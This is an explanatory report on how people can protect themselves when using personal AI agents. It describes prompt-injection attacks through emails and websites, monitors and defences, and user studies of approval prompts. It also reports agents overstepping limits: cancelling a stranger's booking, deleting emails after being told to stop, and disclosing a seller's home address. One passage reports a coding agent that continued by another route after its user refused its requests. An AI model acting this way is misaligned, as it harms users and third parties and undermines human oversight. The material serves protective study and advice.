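This is an illustration, not a forecast. The attempts aren't really independent, because an agent that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. The attacks in the test also came from an AI that OpenAI trained to produce them, and ordinary spam is likely to be weaker. The bulk test of Dots shows how far off the simple calculation can be. At 0.21% per email, about 35 of the 16,600 attack emails should have succeeded, but none did. The product's extra rules may have stopped them, or the emails may have been easier to resist than the attacks in the other test.

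Zero successful attacks in this test is still consistent with a real failure rate of up to about 3% per run. Emails in the same run can affect one another, so it is safer to count the test as 100 runs than as 16,600 separate attempts. If 3% of runs ended in a successful attack, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 runs.

Criminals also consider the total number of victims. An email that fools 0.21% of agents would fool about 210 out of 100,000 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The criminal could then steal from those 210 mailboxes, even though the risk to each user would be quite low. Sending the emails that fail costs almost nothing, which is also why ordinary spam survives.

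### What providers can do

Providers have to do most of the work, because users can't change how the model reads text. They start with training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI trained to find weaknesses in the company's models so that OpenAI could fix them before release. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, whose resistance to indirect attacks was 99.79% per query, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor.

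Training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, and BSI's later guidance says there is no single bulletproof solution. These statements agree with the Australian view that prompt injection has no fix. They are also compatible with the much better test results of 2026, since defences can improve every year without stopping every attack.

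Providers can also build software that limits the damage when the model is fooled. Iqbal designed a system that shows the model one item on a web page at a time, so an advertisement's text can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. Ordinary code then checks whether the item can do what the model proposes, and the system asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

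On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 73.1% of the attacks got past a conventional agent's planning stage. With Iqbal's system, 12.8% did, and each of these could only trigger a request for the user's consent. The system disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower. The 73.1% rate is for a research agent, so it doesn't contradict the low rates for commercial products. The results show that software can contain a fooled model with modest drawbacks. But whether the remaining attacks succeed depends on whether the user spots them, so the wording of the consent request matters.

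Other defences include filters that remove suspicious text and a second AI that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. Filters can miss unfamiliar wording and the second AI can make mistakes, so providers usually combine several defences.

### What users can do

A user's best protection is not to give an agent that reads strangers' content the power to send messages or make payments. This works even if the attack is new and the user never sees it. Splitting the work into separate jobs makes the rule easier to follow.

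| Job | Whose words the agent reads | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new email | Anyone who has the address | Sending, forwarding, creating filters, paying |
| Compare prices and reviews | Shops, advertisers, reviewers | Saved cards, logged-in accounts, the mailbox |
| Summarise a shared document | Everyone who can edit it | Other private files, sending, sharing |
| Send an enquiry from the user's own notes | The user | Little, until the first reply arrives |

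If an agent writes to five removal firms and then handles their replies, it is reading strangers' content while it has permission to send messages, and any reply could contain a planted instruction. The user could read the replies personally, or let the agent draft answers but send them personally. Passing one agent's notes to another doesn't fully solve the problem, because the notes may include the planted instruction.

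People who want an agent to answer their email can't follow the rule strictly, but they can still require approval for each message and check the recipient and any attachments before agreeing. They should also avoid telling the agent to handle everything without asking, since some of the attacks that worked on Dots involved very permissive requests. It is safer to run an email task on request, or to limit it to known senders if the product allows this, than to let every new message start it.

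Adding "ignore any instructions in emails" to a request is easy and may help a little. It shouldn't be the only protection, because the attacker's text can override it. In one experiment that Iqbal cites, a defence based on wording alone let through 8% of attacks.

For shopping, users can let the agent compare prices, then open the chosen shop's website themselves, check the web address and pay. This takes a minute or two and would have stopped the purchase from the fake Walmart site.

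## Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can do harm when nobody is attacking it. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he doesn't trust personal agents with his email or bank details because someone could take advantage of the agents, and because they could also "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". An agent can overreach in this way just by misunderstanding its task, or by completing it in a way that its user would have refused.

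### Three incidents without an attacker

In the gym case behind the Australian Signals Directorate's August notice, a man whom the press calls Andrew asked his AI agent to book his morning workouts. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for IT workers, the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model use a person's apps and accounts. The agent got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months in advance.

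Andrew then asked whether the agent could also move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation. The agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list and reported that it "actually went through". Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, and it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

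A stranger lost first place in the queue, and perhaps a spot in the class. The removal may not have been permanent, since the gym's staff could presumably have restored the place if someone had told them in time. Andrew reportedly had the agent email the software's provider about the flaw.

The Australian Signals Directorate calls this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew's request was part of the problem. People move up a waiting list only when somebody ahead of them leaves, and he didn't say which ways of moving up were acceptable, though a human assistant would have known.

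The story comes mainly from Andrew, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told ACS that the latest models from the leading labs would usually refuse to do such a thing.

The second incident involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. TechBriefly (2026) reports that in February she told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her main one, it deleted more than 200 emails.

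Yue ordered the agent to stop, but it kept going. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it by instant message. She wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

Her safety instruction was clear, but the agent seems to have lost it. Dataconomy reports that the size of the inbox triggered a process that removed the instruction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* identifies this process as compaction, which shortens the model's text. Six months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations about compaction.

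LatestLY adds that the agent deleted some emails and archived others. The archived ones were still in the mailbox, and email services usually keep deleted messages in a bin for a while, so Yue may have recovered most of them. She bore nearly all of the harm, though anyone waiting for a reply could also have been affected.

The third incident involved Meta's Muse, a mainstream consumer product. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer turned up late at night and received an automated "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb was not there and knew nothing about the deal.

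A seller can call off a sale, but the buyer will still know where Robb lives. The false message and wasted journey also harmed the buyer. The two eventually made amends, and Robb said the outcome could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

Robb learned that the cause was the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to Marketplace, where he had already entered his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. In a narrow sense, then, the agent stayed within its permissions. Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). But permissions don't explain why Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another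 item, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

The three incidents show that careful wording is not enough to stop agents from overreaching. A more precise request might have prevented the gym incident, but Yue had told her agent exactly what not to do. Three cases are too few to show how often agents overreach, especially since reporters choose the most striking stories and two of the three involved OpenClaw, which was most popular with technically skilled users.

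### How far an action can be undone

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, groups agents' actions into categories that people can recognise without technical knowledge: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These categories are useful for writing permission settings, but actions in the same category can differ a lot in how easy they are to undo. For example, deleting something can mean moving an email to the bin, where it can usually be recovered, or wiping the only copy of a photo album.

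The table below sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Delete it | Nothing |
| Add a private calendar entry | Correct or delete it | Nothing, unless someone has relied on it |
| Delete something that has a recovery period | Restore it before the period ends | The loss of anything nobody missed in time |
| Make a payment | Cancel, return the item or get a refund, if the terms allow | A fee, or the whole price |
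| Send a message | Send a correction or an apology | What the recipient now knows, and any promise made |
| Disclose a secret | Change the password or replace the card | Facts that can't be changed, such as a diagnosis |
| Affect another person | Ask that person or a company for help | A lost place, a wasted journey |

The rows are ordered roughly by how hard the action is to undo, not by how serious the mistake is. Wrongly deleting a year of tax records is worse than sending a friend the wrong restaurant address. A single action can belong in several rows. When Muse answered the buyer, it agreed to a sale, disclosed an address and brought someone to Robb's door.

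An action can also become harder to undo before anyone notices it. Gmail keeps deleted messages in the bin for 30 days. If an agent deletes a letter from a child's school along with some newsletters, a parent can find it in the bin the next day but not six weeks later. A calendar entry can be corrected without harm until the agent adds guests, because the software may then send them invitations.

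Disclosure to the agent's provider also belongs on this scale. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all the card's past transactions within seconds.

### When to check first

Checking every action would use up most of the time that an agent saves. A simple rule is to check before the agent acts if:

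**cost of checking < chance of error × unrecoverable loss**

The unrecoverable loss is whatever the user cannot get back after taking every reasonable step to fix the mistake, plus the time spent fixing it. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works, with the user's time valued at £12 an hour.

| | Private calendar entry | Non-refundable £800 booking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | 10p (30 seconds) | £1 (5 minutes) |
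| Chance of error | 5% | 2% |
| Unrecoverable loss | 20p (a minute to correct it) | £800 |
| Chance of error × loss | 1p | £16 |
| Check first? | No | Yes |

The agent is more likely to get the calendar entry wrong, but the booking is more important to check because a mistake there could lose the user £800. If the chance of error is 2%, a £1 check is worthwhile for any loss above £50. For an £800 loss, it is worthwhile unless the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 800 bookings. Even if the user would notice only half of the errors, checking would prevent an average loss of £8 per booking at the 2% error rate.

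Small changes to the situation can reverse the answer. Suppose the calendar entry is for a hospital appointment, and missing it would cost the user the equivalent of £40. A 5% chance of missing it is an expected loss of £2, so a 10p check is worthwhile. Or suppose the £800 booking can be cancelled for free within 24 hours. A user who will look at it that evening can let the agent pay first, because correcting an error would take only a few minutes, but a user who won't look for a week should treat the booking as non-refundable.

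Bulk actions need checking more than single actions do. If one email in 200 is worth keeping, deleting one at random is fairly safe, but a batch of 200 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one worth keeping. Scanning the list of senders takes a minute and covers the whole batch.

The chance of error is usually harder to estimate than the size of the loss. Yue had seen weeks of good results, but they came from a test inbox, and the failure appeared only with a larger one. A good record on small tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a big one. When in doubt, it is safer to decide based on the size of the possible loss.

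Users should also count losses to other people. Removing the stranger from the waiting list did not harm Andrew, so he would have had no reason to check if he had counted only his own losses. Some losses, such as a stranger learning where someone lives, can't sensibly be measured in money.

Few people will do this arithmetic before an agent sends an email, so for everyday use, public advice could replace it with a simple rule, "If you couldn't put it right yourself, check before it happens." The rule would require a check before an agent pays for a fixed-date booking, accepts an offer or gives out an address. Keeping the list of checks short also matters, because people may approve requests less carefully when they get too many.

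The rule is only useful if the product gives the user a chance to check. ChatGPT's agent mode did not always do this when Michael and Roesner tested it. With a product like that, the safest option is for the agent to prepare the booking and the user to make it.

### Why verifying the output comes too late

The general advice to verify output assumes that the output is text. An agent may also cancel a booking or empty an inbox, and write a message describing what it did.

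In all three incidents, the user found out quickly. Andrew's agent told him what it had done to the other customer, and he asked it to reverse the removal. Yue saw her emails disappearing and intervened at once. Robb got an update within a day. They could hardly have verified the output much sooner, but by then the other customer had lost the place, the emails were gone and the buyer was outside the house. In the gym case, the agent did the damage during its own attempt at verification, when it removed the customer to test whether it could.

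Checking afterwards is still worthwhile because it lets the user restore a deleted email within the recovery period or cancel a booking before the deadline. It can also reveal a permission that is too broad before the agent uses it again. But the user should check the mailbox, calendar or bank account itself, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake, for example by reporting that it booked the right week when it booked the wrong one.

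Advice should tell people to check the plan before an agent does something that is hard to undo. For a payment, they should check the seller, dates, total price and cancellation terms. For a message, they should check the recipient, any attachments and anything the message promises or reveals. Robb could have spotted his address by reading the text of Muse's reply for a few seconds.

However, asking an agent to show its plan doesn't guarantee that it will wait for an answer. Yan uses Yue's case to argue that an instruction in ordinary language doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, losing her instruction would have done no harm.

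### Who pays for a mistake

The legal position is clearest when a shop runs the agent, since the UK's Competition and Markets Authority holds the shop responsible. Downes gives the example of a shop's agent that automatically reorders milk or toiletries. If the agent misstates the price, the customer can complain to the shop as usual.

The law is much less settled when shoppers run their own agents, which Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, call "custobots". They report that the authority's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or delegates it to a bot. On that view, a shop that advertises a false price is probably still responsible if an agent reads it instead of a person. But Malloch and Rust question whether legal tests based on human behaviour, such as how an "average consumer" would decide, will still make sense when agents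 do the buying.

None of this helps much if the seller's information was accurate and the shopper's agent booked the wrong week. The shopper will probably bear the loss unless the seller's terms or the legal right to cancel protects them. In the UK, people can generally cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of receiving them. That right doesn't cover hotel rooms or flights for fixed dates, where an agent could make some of its most expensive mistakes.

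Downes writes that it is unclear who is responsible if ChatGPT or Gemini directs someone to a fraudulent retailer or misrepresents a product. It is also unclear whether credit card protection and chargeback would apply, so a shopper can't count on getting the money back from the AI company or the bank.

Payment services may offer some protection. PPC Land reports that Link, a payment service that Muse uses, advertises up to £500 per claim for damage, loss or theft, £250 for returns, £500 for price protection and £1,000 under a refund guarantee. The limits are in pounds, but this version of Muse was for the United States, so it is unclear which users are covered. It is also unclear whether the refund guarantee would apply to an £800 booking that went through exactly as the agent requested.

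Compensation for other people is even more uncertain. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told ACS that the user's goal, the AI's autonomy and the booking system's broken authorisation combined to cause the gym incident. That explanation is reasonable, but it means three parties could be to blame, so the customer who lost a place has no obvious one to claim from.

### What to do after a mistake

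The recovery steps in Singapore's advisory suit a security breach. Advice on overreach also needs to deal with deadlines, refunds and the other people involved, in roughly this order:

1. Stop the agent. If it ignores a message, use the product's stop control or remove its access through the settings of the email or shopping account. Yue couldn't stop hers from her phone, so users should find out how to do this before they start, and try it on a harmless task.
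2. Undo whatever has a deadline. Restore deleted files and emails, and cancel bookings while cancellation is still free.
3. Save the evidence. Take screenshots of the request, the permission settings and the activity history before deleting any chats. They may show a seller or bank that the user asked for something different.
4. Contact the people affected. A buyer can be told not to travel, and a gym may be able to restore a place that the agent can't.
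5. Ask for the money back. Start with the seller, then try the card company and any payment service involved. It is worth making a claim even if nobody is sure that the protection applies.
6. Replace any secrets that can be replaced, such as passwords and card numbers. If the agent gave out a home address, tell the other people who live there.
7. Report the error to the agent's provider, and any security flaw to the company whose system has it.

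Users should make these repairs themselves or approve each one. An agent told to "fix this" would have the same access as before and another vague goal.

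## How well people supervise agents in experiments

Most advice about agents relies on a person to approve important actions, watch the agent, or both. In studies of this supervision from 2025 and 2026, participants caught some problems but approved many actions that nobody had asked for, and few noticed when an attacker had manipulated the agent.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

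Users can answer approval prompts one at a time, but they can also set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for a class of actions. Standing rules ought to work better, since people can think about them once, undisturbed, instead of answering the same question many times a day. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults, none of whom worked in the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel to the airport and trip planning. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

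The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight go ahead and sending the other ten to the participant. The third group set a standing rule for each of Yan's four categories of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information). Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

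| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the type and order of the actions, Yan found that their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This means they let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person in one day. The 14.5-point gap with automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the best group let through two in five overreach actions.

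The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Together, the 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions:

- "Ask" rules sent 199 of them to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66.
- "Allow" rules let 15 go ahead without a prompt.
- "Never" rules blocked 31.

So participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

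A "never" rule would have been especially useful for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach and blocking them would not have interfered with the job. Only ten people chose it, while the 23 who chose "ask" received 46 prompts about private information and approved 32. In other categories, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that were part of the job.

Participants who had set rules were also more likely to approve overreach when a prompt appeared. The table shows the share of prompts each group approved.

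| Overreach action | Approving each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
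| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The study doesn't explain this difference. Part of it may arise because people with a "never" rule, who were probably the most cautious, saw no prompts. This can't explain all of it, because the overall blocking rate includes everything that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

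Approving overreach can be reasonable. Someone may be glad of a call to the airport, or decide that $12 insurance is good value. But some approvals contradicted the answers participants gave to questions about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of these they approved the action. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a user who means "never" would be safer setting that as the rule.

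In the automated review group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people still decided whether to block them. The group's results therefore show less about AI reviewers than its name suggests. Participants had eight fewer harmless prompts to deal with than the first group, but did not block more overreach.

Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, which weakened the random assignment. But among the 94 people originally recruited, the gap between that group and the group that approved each action was larger, at 25 points.

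### Noticing a manipulated agent

The prompts in Yan's study described each action openly. An attacker would try to hide what the agent is doing, so a manipulated agent is harder to supervise. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 participants from an online research panel and gave each of them three tasks to do with agents set up to deceive participants.

There were nine tasks. In one, a malicious email made the agent collect personal details from other messages, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence. In another, a tampered ride-booking tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare. In a third, the agent copied details of the user's recent heart surgery into a flight booking.

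After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving an attack. To identify an attack correctly, a participant also had to describe how it worked. Among people who saw only a general disclaimer, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified one.

The difference affects what a user does next. Someone who finds an agent's email slightly odd might rewrite it, while a user who realises that another email is controlling the agent would know to stop the agent and disconnect the mailbox.

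The researchers compared three kinds of warning:

| Warning | What participants saw | Perceived an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | A small icon and warning beside every response | 20.0% |
| Interruptive alert | A message that stopped work when the output was suspicious, until the user acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Only 24% of people in the first group noticed the disclaimer. The interruptive alert worked best, but three quarters of those who received it still noticed nothing wrong.

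The alert also helped much more with some tasks than others. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised perception from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email and from 7.9% to 15% for travel. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A strange spelling in a letter is easy to see, but a padded fare looks normal unless the user looks up the real price. Email and travel, where the alert helped least, are much closer to what people want from a personal agent.

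Warnings sometimes backfired. Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI more after seeing reminders or alerts. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Everyone received some kind of warning, so the study can't show whether the disclaimer was better than no warning. Every task also contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would suspect something was wrong when there was no attack. A real product could show the interruptive alert only if its software had already detected something suspicious.

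### Not seeing the problem

Supervisors can miss a problem because they are looking at the wrong part of the screen. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data or a false deadline. Each of the 22 participants did eight short tasks alone, such as buying a product or posting a comment, and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

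Participants tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones," meaning the other products on the page. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone.

The display made supervision harder. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants described switching back and forth and often missing something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked the cheapest product, but wasn't sure.

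In the email attack that Li and colleagues designed, the agent removed the evidence from the mailbox, so checking the mailbox more carefully afterwards wouldn't have revealed the attack.

### Not understanding what to check

People can also check carefully but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

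Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They had rarely skipped checking altogether, as a count of how far they got shows:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
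| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 found in other ways |

The biggest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the same example or asking the agent to check its work.

In one task, for example, the agent had to calculate what a customer owed, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the customer should owe nothing, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Similarly, someone booking a hotel could check the price three times without noticing that the booking is for the wrong month.

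Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so practice at delegating work may not teach people how to check it.

### Getting used to prompts

Habituation means that people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. The best evidence here on how it affects agents' users comes from people who use coding agents at work. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

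About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after seeing similar requests again and again, "stopped caring." Another complained that stopping "every 10 seconds" to click something defeated the purpose of working faster. These self-reports may well overstate how carefully people read the requests.

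Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But people who are used to approving reasonable requests can easily approve an unreasonable one out of habit.

The programming experiment suggests that people may become less attentive after a single success. When a task with a silent defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second result comes from just six people, so it may be partly luck.

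Yan's experiment lasted about 11 minutes, too short to measure habituation properly. The group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Eighteen prompts in one sitting may be manageable, but that result is little evidence of how someone will treat the five-hundredth prompt.

### Trusting the agent too much

A user who trusts the agent may read a prompt and still assume that the agent is right. Showing fewer prompts might help habituated users, who stop reading them, but a trusting user needs evidence that the agent could be wrong.

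In the programming study, participants were highly confident in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix the silent defect. One said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. The time they spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart signals, but neither reliably showed who was supervising well.

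Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about when they stop checking the AI's work. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People often have good reason to trust an agent more over time, and checking it less is sensible once it has earned some trust, as long as the next task is similar and the stakes are no higher.

Feeling in control was not a reliable sign of good supervision either. Yan's three groups rated their control similarly high but blocked very different amounts of overreach.

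### Where oversight helped

On the manipulative websites, people supervising an agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) With pre-ticked boxes, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%, and with trick questions from 45% to 82%. Participants often succeeded by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation.

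Part of the participants' success was due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulative designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants supervising Operator avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time for those 11 designs, but only 25% to 82% of the time for the other five. Asking the user was sensible, but the user quite often then agreed to the manipulation. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one person's decision could change it by around nine points.

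Approval prompts work better when they show enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the raw invoices in a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a careful user could easily approve the request.

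The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
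| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt shows the user that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this breaks the rule.

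Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the last two kinds of prompt did equally badly, with people approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each group.

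With the better prompts, however, people took about twice as long to decide as they did with a short description, and they refused slightly more legitimate requests. This much detail therefore makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

Software could stop some of these actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracked where the contents of each file came from and compared the agent's next action with the user's instructions. When the monitor could block actions, attack runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small AI model, and from 58 to 7 with another. The agents completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120 with each model. But the monitor needs a full record of what the agent does. When the researchers removed part of that record, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

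The most practical lesson for users is to save the "ask" setting for decisions that depend on the circumstances. Someone who can't think of a reason for an agent to read their bank transactions is better off choosing "never", if the product offers it. When a prompt appears, it helps to ask "Did I ask for this?" before "Would this be useful?", because most of the overreach in Yan's study looked useful.

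Refusing a single request is also weaker than setting a rule. An interviewee in the practitioners' study refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A "never" rule covers a whole class of actions, if the software enforces it.

### How far the results apply at home

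The programming studies show how attention and trust change, but their percentages don't transfer to household tasks. Most people would find a hotel booking easier to check than Python code, but programmers have automatic tests and detailed records of changes, while a home user may have only a short message on a phone. Results also varied between programming tasks, with participants fixing 8% of the silent defects in one and 75% in another.

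Technical expertise may not help much with hidden attacks. In the study of manipulated agents, among people who saw only the disclaimer, 6.8% of those with advanced technical expertise perceived an attack, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to think the public did badly simply because they lacked technical skills.

People could supervise agents better or worse in a simulation than they would at home. Nobody in Yan's study could lose money or have their real messages read, so participants had less reason to be careful. They also had to guess what a fictional traveller wanted, whereas real users know whether they want a lounge pass. In the practitioners' survey, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to change or delete something, or to gain extra privileges, so people seem to take more care when the stakes are higher.

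But participants also had advantages that home users lack. Most were doing little besides the task, and problems were far more common than they should be in everyday life. In the study of approval prompts, half of the requests were unsafe. If a home user's agent makes one serious mistake in a thousand actions, the prompt for it may arrive after months of harmless prompts, while the user is cooking dinner.

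Several experiments used agents that are now out of date. Li and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o, which is much easier to trick than current models. Users of newer agents should have fewer mistakes to catch, but may be less alert to them.

None of these experiments followed people for months as they used a personal agent with their own accounts. Such a study could show how quickly people stop reading prompts, whether they return to their standing rules after a mistake, and how often their supervision prevents a real loss.

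## Which ways of picturing an agent help people supervise it

Many people who missed a problem in the experiments had checked the agent's work but looked at the wrong thing. What people check depends partly on how they picture the agent. For example, someone who thinks of it as an assistant may check only whether the job is finished.

### What research on mental models shows

Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight "folk models", or theories of how attacks work, that untrained home computer users relied on. Four were about viruses and other malware, and four were about hackers. People used these models to choose security software and to justify ignoring expert advice. Wash argues that this helps explain why botnets, networks of hijacked home computers, are so hard to eliminate. For example, people who think hackers want bank details may see no reason to protect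 an old computer that holds none, but the criminals behind a botnet want the computer itself.

*A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study in Germany and found eleven models, eight of them similar to Wash's. An agent's users could easily make the botnet mistake too, by assuming that nobody would bother to attack them, but a criminal who emails 100,000 mailboxes doesn't need to know who owns them.

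A wrong mental model can still be useful. Someone who thinks computer viruses spread like flu is wrong about the mechanism, but may sensibly avoid files from strangers. Wash and Rader (2011) therefore argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that home users don't need to think more like security experts to protect themselves. By that standard, a good picture of an agent leads people to take the right action, even if it leaves out most of how the software works.

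Telling people more may not help. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users and found that those with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say they protected their computers. The survey asked about beliefs and actions at the same time, so the link is a correlation, and protecting their computers may lead people to form firmer beliefs.

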